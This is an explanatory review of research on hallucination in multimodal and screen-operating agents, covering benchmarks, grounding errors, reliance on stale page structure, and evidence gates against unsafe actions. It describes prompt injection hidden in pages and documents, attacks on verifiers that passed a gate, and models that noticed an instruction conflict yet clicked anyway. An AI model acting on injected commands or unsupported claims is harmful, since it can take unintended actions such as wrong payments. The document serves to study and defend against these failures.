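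Across four ways of connecting the agents, ViF reduced the snowballing score by about 30 to 40%. It increased the running time for LLaVA-NeXT-7B by 8 to 13%. The snowballing score, which the researchers designed themselves, multiplies GPT-5's rating of an error's severity by a weight that rises steeply with the distance the error has travelled. In a chain with a total distance of 10, an error at distance 2 has a weight of 0.05 and one at distance 8 has a weight of 0.95. Conventional measures improved less. With LLaVA-NeXT-7B and densely connected agents, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 43.0% to 41.2%, and POPE accuracy rose from 91.0% to 93.3%.

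The same study tested five defences designed for single models, including methods that change attention or decoding. In the group of agents, all five lowered the average score on the ordinary benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.6%, and one increased snowballing by 18%. A method that makes one model's captions more accurate may therefore fail when several agents discuss the captions.

InEx is partly protected against snowballing, because the decision agent receives the original image every time and the discussion is short. ViF would be hard to add to a team of models from different companies, since their APIs don't normally exchange visual tokens. Such agents could still send one another the original image file and the coordinates of the region that supports a claim, so the next agent could at least check the claim.

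### One model with the same amount of computation

InEx may do better partly because it uses more computation for each question. A fair comparison would let one model use the same amount, for instance by answering 70 times and taking a majority vote. Yang and colleagues didn't run such a test. The three competing methods also use far fewer model calls, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from cooperation and how much from extra computation.

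Researchers have tested this with text, with conflicting results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and groups the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require linking several facts. The single agents consistently matched or beat the groups. *PACE* (2026) breaks down a similar comparison by Tran and Kiela. Debate led by 7.7 points with 100 tokens, but that budget was so small that it cut off the reasoning of both the single agent and the group. From 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent led by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

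*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It compared majority voting, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents (which combines several models' answers) at equal computation. The multi-agent methods were more efficient with well-chosen settings, and mixture-of-agents did best. The two studies used different tasks and counted computation differently, so neither result is a general rule. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate had only a slight average advantage over majority voting.

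The comparison could come out differently for images. If a model's encoder consistently misrepresents a digit, even 70 votes from that model won't correct it, but a detector or a high-resolution crop might with a single call. *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) tests agents that exchange visual evidence against voting, self-refinement and text-only debate on image questions. These methods would suit a comparison with InEx too, provided each gets the same computation.

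A developer could also spend the computation on a better model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Model Efficiency*, found that a large vision-language model that writes short answers can be faster than a small one that writes long ones. On POPE with random absent objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 89.5% with the full InEx system, while InternVL-2.5 scored 94.3% without any defence in Kim and colleagues' tests. The two studies may not have used exactly the same questions, but the gap suggests that replacing an old model can help more than adding three agents to check it.

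## Clicking on things that are not on the screen: GUI-HalluBench

The tests of InEx end with a statement about a picture. An agent that operates a computer has to give a place on the screen instead, and software then clicks there. Researchers call finding that place grounding. *GoClick* (2026) writes the task as a function:

$$c = g(I, L; \varphi),$$

where $I$ is the screenshot, $L$ is a description such as "the blue submit button", and $\varphi$ stands for the model's parameters. The result $c$ is either the centre of the element or the corners of a box around it. The function returns coordinates for every description, including one that fits nothing on the screen. GUI-HalluBench tests what models do with such descriptions (GUI stands for graphical user interface).

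### From an instruction to a click

Suppose a user asks an agent to export a report. The agent looks at the screenshot, decides to press "Export" and describes that button to a grounding model, which may be a separate model or another call to the same one. Most grounding models write the click's coordinates as text, digit by digit. If the model writes (0.71, 0.23) for a screenshot of 1,280 by 800 pixels, the software clicks 909 pixels from the left and 184 from the top. If the model had written 0.61 instead of 0.71, the click would have landed 128 pixels further left, probably on another button.

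The encoder makes precision harder. *GUI-Actor* (2025) points out that it represents the screen in coarse squares, while the coordinates refer to single pixels.

A poor description of the target can also cause a wrong click. *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which explains how to turn video tutorials into training examples for agents, lists descriptions that send a grounding model to the wrong pixel. Some name a whole panel instead of the button in it. Others say only "the X" when every row of a list has one. The report advises adding a position only when it is certain, because "a wrong position hurts more than none".

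### Wrong elements and invented elements

*Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, CVPR 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In a confusion hallucination, the model chooses a real element that resembles the right one, such as a photo-search icon instead of the camera app. In a fabricated hallucination, it gives plausible coordinates for an element that isn't on the screen, such as 17 November in a calendar that doesn't show that date.

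Other researchers divide the errors differently. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, separate clicks that narrowly miss the right icon from clicks near another icon. They use "confusion hallucination" for a click that is not near any icon, so the term has different meanings in the two papers. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) adds errors in understanding the instruction.

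| Error | Example | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong element | Clicks "Import" when "Export" is also on the screen | Read the label at the chosen point |
| Invented element | Gives coordinates for an "Export" button that isn't there | Ask whether the element is present |
| Near miss | Clicks a few pixels above "Export" | Enlarge the region and locate the button again |
| Label instead of field | Clicks the words "First Name" instead of the text box below them | Check what type of element is at that point |
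| Invented goal | Told to click the button above a date, decides that the user wants to save a favourite | Compare the stated reason with the instruction |

### How the researchers built GUI-HalluBench

1. Zhang, Jing and colleagues gathered about 5,000 screens from phones, websites and desktop programs. The English ones came from two existing datasets, and the researchers collected the Chinese ones from popular apps.
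2. An object detector found the icons and a text reader found the words. A model put the results into one format, and people corrected them.
3. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen3-Max judged which screens were suitable and proposed misleading requests. For a phone's control panel, for example, one proposal was a "Dark Mode" switch, which the panel could plausibly have but doesn't.
4. An annotator chose the best proposal for each screen and three others checked it. All three agreed on 96.7% of the labels.

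The final set has 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese screens. About 60% of the requests are for an element that is not on the screen, and the rest are for an element with a similar one nearby.

Each screen also comes with a parsing task, in which the model lists every icon and piece of text and draws a box around each. A listed element counts as a match if the area its box shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. If a screen has 20 elements and the model lists 25, of which 10 match, its precision is 40% (10 of 25) and its recall is 50% (10 of 20). A third score compares the model's description of each matched element with the correct one.

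### Results for ten of the models

The parsing column averages the three parsing scores over both languages. The last column averages the four scores before it.

| Model | Parsing | Right element, English | Right element, Chinese | Absent element rejected, English | Absent element rejected, Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.2% | 47.2% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 67.4% | 57.2% |
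| Claude Computer Use | 37.7% | 48.1% | 45.5% | 66.7% | 65.9% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 41.6% | 50.7% | 49.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 60.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.7% | 58.5% | 63.9% | 64.0% | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.1% | 62.2% | 64.4% | 67.8% | 69.6% | 66.0% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 16.1% | 45.0% | 47.2% | 34.7% | 37.5% | 41.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 26.7% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 41.1% | 38.1% | 45.1% |
| JEDI-7B | 35.1% | 63.3% | 61.3% | 43.5% | 39.1% | 51.8% |
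| GUI-Actor-7B | 51.8% | 64.9% | 62.1% | 62.5% | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 55.4% | 66.0% | 67.4% | 62.5% | 63.7% | 64.9% |

The first five are general models, and the others specialise in operating screens. The general models rejected about two-thirds of the absent elements, while OS-Atlas, UI-TARS and JEDI rejected well under half. UI-TARS chose the right element slightly more often than GPT-4o, so poor visual perception is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that specialised training consists mostly of examples where the target is present.

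The prompt makes these rates hard to interpret. It requires the model to output only coordinates and includes no warning that the element might be missing, so a model can reject an absent element only by breaking the required format. A specialist model that follows the format strictly will score badly even if it could have recognised that the element was absent.

The paper's separate results for phones, desktops and websites look like a mistake. For Qwen3-VL-8B they are 58.1%, 62.2% and 67.8%, the same as its parsing average and its two English scores in the main results. The claim that phone screens are harder therefore needs better evidence.

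### Misreading the screen and misplacing the click

Zhang, Jing and colleagues argue that both errors come from poor parsing. Across models, the average parsing and hallucination scores have a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean that both scores put the models in the same order.

The parsing average correlates less strongly with rejecting absent elements (0.51 in English and 0.68 in Chinese) than with choosing the right element (0.75 and 0.87). GPT-4o has one of the worst parsing scores but one of the best rejection rates. Parsing and choosing both require a model to write accurate coordinates, so some of their correlation may reflect skill with coordinates instead of an understanding of the screen.

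The simplest defence tested supports the same conclusion. It instructs the model to list all the elements first and then locate the one requested. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average from 66.0% to 67.7% and GPT-4o's from 57.2% to 58.7%. For all four models and in both languages, the gain was larger for choosing the right element than for rejection, although the paper describes the effect as most evident in rejection. Listing what is on a screen apparently helps a model compare "Import" with "Export" more than it helps the model conclude that "Export" is missing.

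### Fine-tuning on absent elements

The stronger defence trains the model further on about 1.2 million examples. Most come from public datasets of ordinary grounding tasks, questions about screens and general conversations. The researchers added 20,000 screens with complete lists of their elements, and 10,000 grounding examples in which the target is confusing or absent. They took the screens from sources that do not overlap with the benchmark, and one annotator removed poor labels.

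The visual encoder stays frozen, as does the small network that passes its output to the language model. The language model learns through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA .$$

Here $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 32$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

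| Model | Right element, English | Absent element rejected, English | Average, both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% → 69.1% | 67.8% → 74.3% | 66.0% → 73.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.5% → 68.6% | 64.0% → 67.9% | 63.2% → 69.1% |

Qwen's parsing precision on English screens rose from 28.6% to 58.4%. Because the encoder did not change, the visual tokens must already have contained much of the information that the language model was not using. But the training labels came from the same detector and text reader as the benchmark's labels, so the model may partly have learned how these tools draw boxes.

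The tuned Qwen model still gave coordinates for about a quarter of the absent elements. It is also unclear how much the 10,000 special examples contributed, because they make up less than 1% of the data and the researchers did not train a comparison model without them.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues do not report testing the tuned models on ordinary grounding benchmarks, so the models may have become less accurate on them. The tuned models' higher accuracy on confusing elements is somewhat reassuring, because those elements are on the screen and a model that had learned to reject everything would have missed them.

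### Newer models still act when they should stop

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and the tested version of Claude date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a related problem. Its benchmark, ConflictGUI, pairs ordinary instructions for phone apps with impossible versions. Some of these contradict themselves, such as an instruction to click the delete button to save a file. Others don't match the screen, such as an instruction to click the red button when all the buttons are blue. The agent should stop and report the conflict, and it has an action for doing so.

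| Model and defence | Ordinary instructions carried out | Stopped: contradictory instruction | Stopped: instruction does not fit the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, none | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5, prompt | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompt | 67.2% | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, none | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, prompt | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
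| Qwen3-VL-32B, ConflictGuard | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.4% |

The prompt requires the model to check that the instruction makes sense and fits the screen before acting. It did not reduce GPT-5's performance on ordinary instructions, so some of the failures come from models not checking rather than being unable to. Some models mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and clicked anyway.

ConflictGuard combines the prompt with activation steering. The researchers compute a direction for each kind of conflict from pairs of possible and impossible instructions. When the model's current activation is similar enough to either direction, the program adds another vector that makes the model more likely to stop. When the researchers instead steered Qwen3-VL-8B on every instruction, its success on ordinary ones fell from 70.8% to 46.2%.

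These tests cover single steps. A small trial used longer tasks, 50 possible and 50 impossible, where the conflict appeared only after several steps, for instance when the agent reached a page and the requested item was missing. Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in 2% of the impossible tasks without a defence, 12% with the prompt and 36% with ConflictGuard. The overall averages imply that success on possible tasks fell only from 50% to 48%. ConflictGuard therefore helps in a working agent, but much less than in the single-step tests.

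The same model can also score very differently on different tests. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected almost 70% of absent elements in GUI-HalluBench but, according to Huang and colleagues, only 19.2% of the impossible requests in *VenusBench-GD* (2025). VenusBench-GD accepts a refusal only in a prescribed form, such as the coordinates (−1, −1), whereas GUI-HalluBench uses a second model to recognise refusals that are worded differently. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a newer VenusBench-GD score of 80.1% for a model with 27 billion parameters, but this is an average over ordinary and impossible requests, so the model could have refused a much smaller share of the impossible ones.

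### "Export" on a screen without an export button

Suppose an agent has to click "Export", but the toolbar contains only "New", "Save", "Share" and "Print". If "Export" was often at the top right in the grounding model's training data, the model might output the coordinates (0.93, 0.06), where this program has its "Share" button. The click could then send an unfinished report to other people.

The correct answer is that the screen shows no "Export" button. The agent can then open the File menu, scroll, or ask the user. It shouldn't immediately abandon the task, because an element missing from the screen may still exist elsewhere in the program.

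A grounding system needs some way to give that answer. *LookAgain* (2026) provides one tool to propose a box and another to confirm it or report, with a reason, that the instruction doesn't apply. *AdaGround* (2026) asks the model separately whether any element on the screen fits the instruction. It also draws a red circle at a proposed location and asks whether the circle is on the right element. If the model rejects the location, the program marks it with a red cross and searches the whole screen again. As with other self-checks, the model may approve its own misreadings.

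Many benchmarks give developers no reason to add such an answer, because they include only requests for elements that are on the screen. This rewards guessing, as right-or-wrong grading does for text. The hypothetical results below compare a model that always clicks with one that can report that an element is missing. Each model gets 90 requests for elements that are present and 10 for elements that are absent.

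| | Always clicks | Can report an absence |
|---|---|---|
| Present elements found | 63 of 90 | 60 of 90 |
| Absent elements reported | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Score without the absent cases | 70% | 67% |
| Score with them | 63% | 68% |
| Unsafe action rate | 100% | 20% |

Without cases where the target is absent from the screen, the more dangerous model scores higher. If a benchmark includes only a few such cases, the average can still hide the problem. *GroundGUI* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists results on OSWorld-G, a benchmark of desktop screens that includes refusal cases. GTA1-32B averages 65.2% although it scores zero on refusals. The paper's own model, GroundGUI-8B, averages 65.4% and gets 22.2% of the refusals right, the best refusal score in the comparison.

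Training can reward guessing in the same way. Of the 14 grounding datasets that Xie and colleagues compare, only theirs and one other contain refusal examples. They made theirs by pairing instructions with unrelated screens and having a model confirm that the request was impossible. But in the last stage of training, their model earns a reward of 1 for a click inside the target box and 0 for anything else, including a reply without a click. The examples for this stage come from a dataset without refusals, so it can only teach the model to click, whatever the model learned earlier about absent elements.

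### Using coordinate probabilities as a warning

A model might reveal its uncertainty while it writes the digits. If it is choosing between 6 and 7 for the first digit, it may be unsure about a small distance, while a choice between 2 and 7 suggests two different places on the screen. Tao and colleagues propose a peak sharpness score to detect this. Let $v_0, \dots, v_9$ be the values the model gives to the ten digits, with the largest, $m$, at digit $p$. The score multiplies $m$ by a weighted average of the slopes on both sides of the peak:

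$$\text{PSS} = 4.5 \cdot m \cdot \frac{p\,|a_{\text{left}}| + (9-p)\,|a_{\text{right}}|}{9},$$

where $a_{\text{left}}$ is the average change per digit from 0 up to $p$, and $a_{\text{right}}$ the average change from $p$ up to 9. A separate rule covers peaks at 0 and 9.

The formula has a flaw. An average change from one digit to another depends only on the two end values, because everything between them cancels out. The score therefore simplifies to

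$$\text{PSS} = m\left(m - \frac{v_0 + v_9}{2}\right).$$

If the values are probabilities, a model that gives 0.7 to digit 6 and 0.3 to digit 7 scores 0.49, and so does a model that gives 0.7 to digit 6 and 0.3 to digit 2. As printed, the formula mostly measures the size of the largest value and can't distinguish uncertainty between two nearby places from uncertainty between two distant ones.

The score is still somewhat informative. In tests on ordinary screens, UGround-V1-2B averaged 0.52 for correct clicks, 0.43 for near misses and 0.25 for other errors. Qwen2-VL-7B's averages barely differed from one another, at 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. Even UGround's scores overlap a great deal. If they are normally distributed, flagging clicks that score below 0.4 would catch about 73% of its worst errors but also 34% of its correct clicks, so a person who has to confirm flagged clicks would be interrupted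 often.

The target was on the screen in all of these tests, so they don't show whether a flat distribution indicates an invented element. A model that strongly tends to place "Export" at the top right could give those coordinates with high confidence even when it isn't there. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) samples several predictions and takes the region where they overlap. This method has the same limitation, since all the samples may reflect the same tendency.

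Near misses are easier to fix. About 36% of ShowUI-2B's errors on ordinary screens were within 0.05 of the target, on a scale where the screen measures 1. Tao and colleagues crop the screenshot to 80% of its width and height around the first prediction and query the model again. This raised ShowUI-2B's accuracy from 75.1% to 79.0% and UGround's from 77.7% to 79.1%, although both did worse on icons on phones. Cropping also raised UGround's average sharpness on its worst errors from 0.25 to 0.46, so the model became more confident even when it was wrong.

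### Choosing from a list of detected elements

Another approach doesn't let the model write coordinates. A detector finds and numbers the elements on the screen, the model picks a number, and the program clicks the centre of that element. This rules out clicks on empty space and most near misses. A matching program might also check whether "Export" is on the screen by scoring how well each label fits and rejecting everything below 0.8. If the best matches are "Share" at 0.55 and "Save" at 0.40, the program reports that "Export" is absent.

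The rejection rule prevents the invented element. If the program always took the best match, it would click "Share". The list also has to be complete, because if the detector overlooks a real "Export" button, the program will wrongly report it missing.

GUI-Actor avoids written coordinates in another way. A special token attends directly to squares of the image, the model proposes several regions, and a small verifier picks the most plausible one. GUI-Actor was among the best models in GUI-HalluBench at choosing the right element, but even without written coordinates, it still returned a location for 37.5% of the absent elements on English screens and 43.1% on Chinese ones.

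### When the page structure contradicts the pixels

The list of elements can also come from the page structure, the text description that software provides alongside the picture. This is usually the document object model (DOM) for a web page and often the accessibility tree for other programs. An agent can read a price or a button's label there without relying on its visual encoder, so it can use the structure to check a screenshot. But the screenshot and the structure can differ, for example when a price changes after the agent has captured the structure.

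Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, a study from July, measured which source models follow, a property they call visual state reliance. They prepared 735 probes, each a multiple-choice question about something on a real screen:

- In 230 probes, they left the screenshot alone and edited the structure to contradict it.
- Another 225 came from 38 live websites where the two already differed.
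- A further 250 concerned phone-screen elements that were listed in the structure but possibly invisible.
- The remaining 30 were visible elements, included for comparison.

The central measure, the Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG), counts only the set $C$ of probes that a model answers correctly from the screenshot alone:

$$\text{PFG} = \frac{\text{probes in } C \text{ answered from the structure when the two conflict}}{\text{all probes in } C}.$$

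If a model reads 90 of 100 screenshots correctly but gives the structure's false value for 45 of those 90 when it receives both the screenshot and the structure, its gap is 0.5. The gap therefore excludes errors caused by misreading the screenshot. These are the results for 120 probes about text on web pages.

| Model | Correct from the screenshot alone | Follows the false structure | PFG |
|---|---|---|---|
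| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 72% | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 77% | 0.71 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 79% | 0.75 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 51% | 0.45 |

Two people given both sources followed the false structure only 3% of the time. The models' errors mostly come from copying. When the researchers blanked out the false value inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model returned to the correct answer in 63% of the cases where it had followed the structure, compared with only 3% when they blanked out the same number of random tokens from the structure.

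The problem also occurs on unedited pages. When the structure contained an outdated price, clock or counter, the four openly available models followed it in 38 to 88% of cases, though this estimate rests on only 42 probes from 11 sites. Two human auditors confirmed that certain elements were invisible, yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported 99% of them as visible and Qwen3-VL-30B reported 19%. A stale structure can therefore make an agent report a nonexistent "Export" button that it would not have reported from the image alone.

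The form of the action also affects how often a model follows a false structure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 11% of cases when it had to give coordinates, 90% when it had to choose a number from a list, and 98% when it had to name the label. But with coordinates, it made far more errors when nothing was wrong, and it acted on an invisible element in 84% of cases where the structure contained one. A matching program is safer if it builds its list from the current screenshot.

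Models also rarely recovered after acting on false information. In short web tasks, the researchers falsified the structure only at the first step. If the task needed at least two steps and the model began by following the false value, it recovered in at most 3% of cases.

Telling GPT-5.4 to trust the screenshot reduced its gap from 0.51 to 0.05 when it answered questions. A similar instruction hardly helped four open models when they had to act. They still clicked the element named by the false structure in 92–97% of cases. A program that checked a crop of the chosen element, and searched the other elements on the screen if the crop didn't match, cut the error rate from 96–100% to 56–75%.

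The structure is still a useful second source. When the researchers blurred the relevant part of the screenshot and kept the structure accurate, access to the structure raised accuracy from below 60% to at least 95%. But a model given both sources at once may simply copy the structure, in which case its answer doesn't confirm that the two agree. If an invoice shows 1,480 euros but its structure still contains an old total of 7,480, the model may report 7,480 and appear to have checked both sources.

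To use the structure as a check, an agent should first read the amount from the screenshot alone. Ordinary software can then compare that reading with the amount in a freshly captured structure. If they differ, the software can hold the payment until it has captured both the screenshot and the structure again. The evidence gates in the next case make such comparisons before an action.

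## Requiring outside evidence before an action: evidence-carrying agents

An evidence gate is a program between an agent and its tools that blocks each action until something other than the agent's own words confirms the facts that make the action safe. Zhang, Zheng and Yang proposed such a gate for multimodal agents in *Hallucination as Exploit* (May 2026). In their design, called evidence-carrying multimodal agents (ECA), the model can interpret a screenshot, make plans and propose tool calls, but nothing it writes counts as evidence for those calls.

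The gate targets "hallucination-to-action conversion", in which an agent makes an unsupported claim, uses it to satisfy a condition for an action, and acts when it should have stopped.

### Facts that an action depends on

Many false claims don't affect what an agent should do. Zhang and colleagues call a condition an action-critical predicate if changing whether it is true, with the user's instruction and the rules unchanged, would change the correct decision about the action. The possible decisions are to allow the action, ask the user or block it. The colour of a supplier's logo makes no difference to a payment, but the account number does.

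They measure the problem with the hallucination-to-action conversion rate (HACR):

$$\text{HACR} = \frac{\text{unsupported action-critical claims that reach an unsafe action}}{\text{all unsupported action-critical claims}}.$$

If an agent makes 40 such claims while processing invoices and acts on 10 of them, its HACR is 25%. Unlike the unsafe action rate, which counts tasks, HACR counts claims, and a single task can involve several.

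A false claim can arise in two ways. In a prompt injection, the agent follows a command hidden in a web page or document. In what the researchers call belief flow, the agent comes to believe something false without being given a command, for instance that a page belongs to the official domain. A filter that searches for hidden commands would not flag an honest invoice whose first digit is hard to read.

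### Schemas, certificates and the gate

An action schema lists the predicates that each kind of action requires. For a click at the point $(x,y)$ on an element with label $\ell$, the schema is

$$G_{\text{click}}(x,y,\ell) = \{\text{element}(\ell,x,y),\ \text{task match}(\ell),\ \text{safe source}(\ell)\}.$$

The researchers wrote five schemas, for clicking, typing, opening a web address, sending and extracting data, with three or four predicates each. For a click, an element with the stated label must exist at the stated point, fit the task and come from a safe source. The first condition would stop a click on an "Export" button that isn't on the screen. An email needs a trusted recipient, a text that reflects the user's intent and a permitted attachment.

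A certificate is a record that supports one predicate. It has eight fields, filled in here for the invoice:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Type | Text found in a region |
| Value | "1,480.00" |
| Region | The box around the figure |
| Source | Page 1 of the invoice file |
| Verifier | The text reader |
| Confidence | 0.93 |
| Time | 10:42:07 |
| Trust label | Untrusted visual content |

The trust label is needed because a text reader can certify that "1,480.00" appears on the page, but not that the company owes that amount. Other types of certificate cover screen elements, objects, spatial relations, document fields and the trustworthiness of a source.

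Three verifiers issue the certificates. One parses the page structure, one is the text reader Tesseract, and one reads the accessibility tree. None is a language model, and all three work from the raw page or image instead of the agent's description of it. An action then goes through five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action and states its claims.
2. The schema turns the action into a list of predicates.
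3. The verifiers issue certificates.
4. The gate checks each predicate against the certificates and decides.
5. A log stores the decision with its evidence, so that someone can later trace a fault to a particular predicate.

The gate allows the action only if every predicate has a matching certificate with enough confidence and a high enough trust label. If the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, the gate asks the user. It blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it or if required information about the source is missing. The same certificates always produce the same decision. Extracting the evidence and deciding took less than 200 milliseconds per task, so a 50-step agent would take at most about 10 seconds longer.

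Gates for text agents use the same principle, but they only need to check whether an email is trustworthy. A gate for screenshots also needs a verifier that reads the amount correctly.

### The misread invoice at the gate

None of the five schemas is for payments, and the click schema alone would let the wrong payment through. The "Pay" button exists, fits the task and belongs to the bank's real page. None of these conditions concerns the amount in the form. A payment therefore needs its own schema, such as this illustrative one:

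| Predicate | Source of the certificate | What it shows | Proposed payment of 7,480 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice states this amount | Text reader, on the original file | 1,480 | Contradicted |
| The purchase order has this amount | The company's order database | 1,480 | Contradicted |
| The account belongs to the supplier | The company's list of approved suppliers | Same account | Supported |
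| The user wants this invoice paid | The user's instruction | Same invoice | Supported |

The gate blocks the payment. The agent can then read the invoice again and propose 1,480 euros, which passes. If the text reader also misreads the amount as 7,480, only the purchase order prevents the error.

The gate's check is harder when there is no purchase order. Zhang and colleagues trust the user's instruction, information from the browser or operating system about where content came from, and lists of approved sources kept outside the page. An amount printed on a supplier's invoice is none of these. In one of their examples, the gate stops a transfer because the instruction to make it came from a bill. A gate that strict would also stop payment of a genuine invoice unless the user or the company's records confirmed the amount.

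The schema above has a gap too, because all four predicates would still be true if the agent paid the 1,480 euros a second time. The schema should also require that the invoice is still unpaid.

### A bound on wrongly allowed actions

Because the gate ignores the model's text, an unsupported claim can get an action through in only three ways. The schema may have missed a condition, the action may have bypassed the gate through a fault in the software, or a verifier may have issued a false certificate. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

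$$\Pr[\text{wrongly allowed}] \le \delta_{\text{schema}} + \delta_{\text{impl}} + \sum_{p \in U} \epsilon_p .$$

Here $\delta_{\text{schema}}$ is the probability of a missed condition, and $\delta_{\text{impl}}$ is the probability of a bypass. $U$ is the set of unsupported predicates that the action needs, and $\epsilon_p$ is the probability that the gate receives an acceptable certificate for predicate $p$ anyway.

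Suppose $\delta_{\text{schema}}$ is 1%, $\delta_{\text{impl}}$ is 0.1%, and the verifiers confirm a wrong amount 2% of the time. The bound is then 3.1%, or at most 31 wrong payments for every 1,000 misread invoices. If the account number is also wrong and the verifiers would confirm it 3% of the time, the bound rises to 6.1%.

The formula is valid but looser than it needs to be. A second error makes the bound worse, even though the gate now has two chances to stop the payment. Every predicate needs a certificate, so both false certificates would have to occur together, which has a probability of at most 2%, the smaller of their individual probabilities. Replacing the sum with its smallest term gives 3.1% in both cases.

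### Two verifiers that fail separately

The gate can also compare several verifiers. For predicates about the source of content, it requires at least one verifier to label the source trusted and none to label it untrusted. If the verifiers err independently, the probability that all of them wrongly support the predicate is at most

$$\epsilon_p^{\text{AND}} \le \prod_i \epsilon_p^{(i)} .$$

If two verifiers have error rates of 2% and 5% and fail independently, both fail on the same case 0.1% of the time. If they tend to fail on the same cases, as checkers that share a model do, that rate can be as high as 2%. A verifier that issues no certificate doesn't count, so a second verifier that reads text from the page structure adds no protection for a scanned invoice with no text there.

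Zhang and colleagues state the bound for pairwise independence, meaning that any two verifiers err independently of each other. That assumption is enough for two verifiers but not for three. Suppose three verifiers each err 10% of the time and each pair errs together 1% of the time, as pairwise independence requires. All three could still err together 1% of the time, ten times the 0.1% that the formula gives.

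Independent verifiers don't help if each one is easy to deceive. When the researchers attacked two unprotected verifiers at once, all 100 attacks passed the gate. After the researchers strengthened the verifiers, none of 300 combined attacks passed. A second verifier still matters, because 40% of the belief-flow attacks in the main test succeeded when the gate consulted only one.

### No unsafe actions in 140 attempts

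That main test is the best evidence for the method, because the verifiers had to extract their own certificates from pages, images and accessibility trees. It has 200 tasks, of which 60 are legitimate, 70 contain injected instructions and 70 have false preconditions. The gate allowed none of the 140 unsafe actions, and the agent completed all 60 legitimate tasks.

The rough $3/n$ limit used for MARCUS would allow a true failure rate of up to 2.1%. The Wilson method, which Zhang and colleagues use, gives a slightly higher limit. It finds the rates $p$ that are compatible with an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ attempts by solving

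$$(\hat{p}-p)^2 = z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With no failures, $\hat{p}=0$ and the equation becomes $p^2 = z^2p(1-p)/n$. One solution is $p=0$, the lower limit. Dividing by $p$ gives the other, $np = z^2(1-p)$, and so

$$p_{\max} = \frac{z^2}{n+z^2} = \frac{3.84}{140+3.84} = 2.67\%.$$

This matches the figure that Zhang and colleagues report. The same formula gives the upper limits for their other tests and for the belief-flow tasks alone:

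| Test | Unsafe actions allowed | Upper limit | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end tasks | 0 of 140 | 2.67% | 60 of 60 |
| Belief flow only | 0 of 70 | 5.2% | – |
| Live browser | 0 of 85 | 4.3% | 30 of 35 |
| Belief flow only | 0 of 45 | 7.9% | – |
| Replay with correct certificates | 0 of 4,805 | 0.08% | 2,683 of 2,683 |

In the browser trials, the verifiers worked on live pages. The success rate on legitimate tasks was lower, at 85.7%, because the gate referred five legitimate actions to the user when it could not verify a web domain. The user could still have approved them, so these tasks did not necessarily fail. With only 35 legitimate tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 94%.

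The limits account for chance but not for how well the tasks represent real use. The researchers created the end-to-end tasks themselves and organised them around categories of attack. The results are therefore good evidence about those attacks but weaker evidence about a genuine invoice with a smudged digit, which the text reader and the model might both misread.

### Replaying 7,488 traces with correct certificates

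The largest test has the lowest upper limit but is the weakest evidence. GPT-5.4 planned actions for 7,488 tasks from six public benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues passed the recorded plans through the gate with certificates they assumed to be correct. This replay, which they call a sanity check, tests only the gate's logic. A gate that blocks every action without a certificate should score zero, and any other result would have revealed a programming error.

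A defence that only warned the model in its prompt let through 58.2% of the unsafe actions. It let through 51.0% on tasks with injected instructions and 85.7% on the 1,000 other tasks. The researchers attribute the higher rate to false beliefs that an instruction filter cannot catch, but all 1,000 tasks come from SafeToolBench, which tests risky tool calls rather than misread screens. Only 306 of the 4,805 unsafe tasks come from VPI-Bench, where the attacks appear in screenshots, and the warning let through 17.0% of those.

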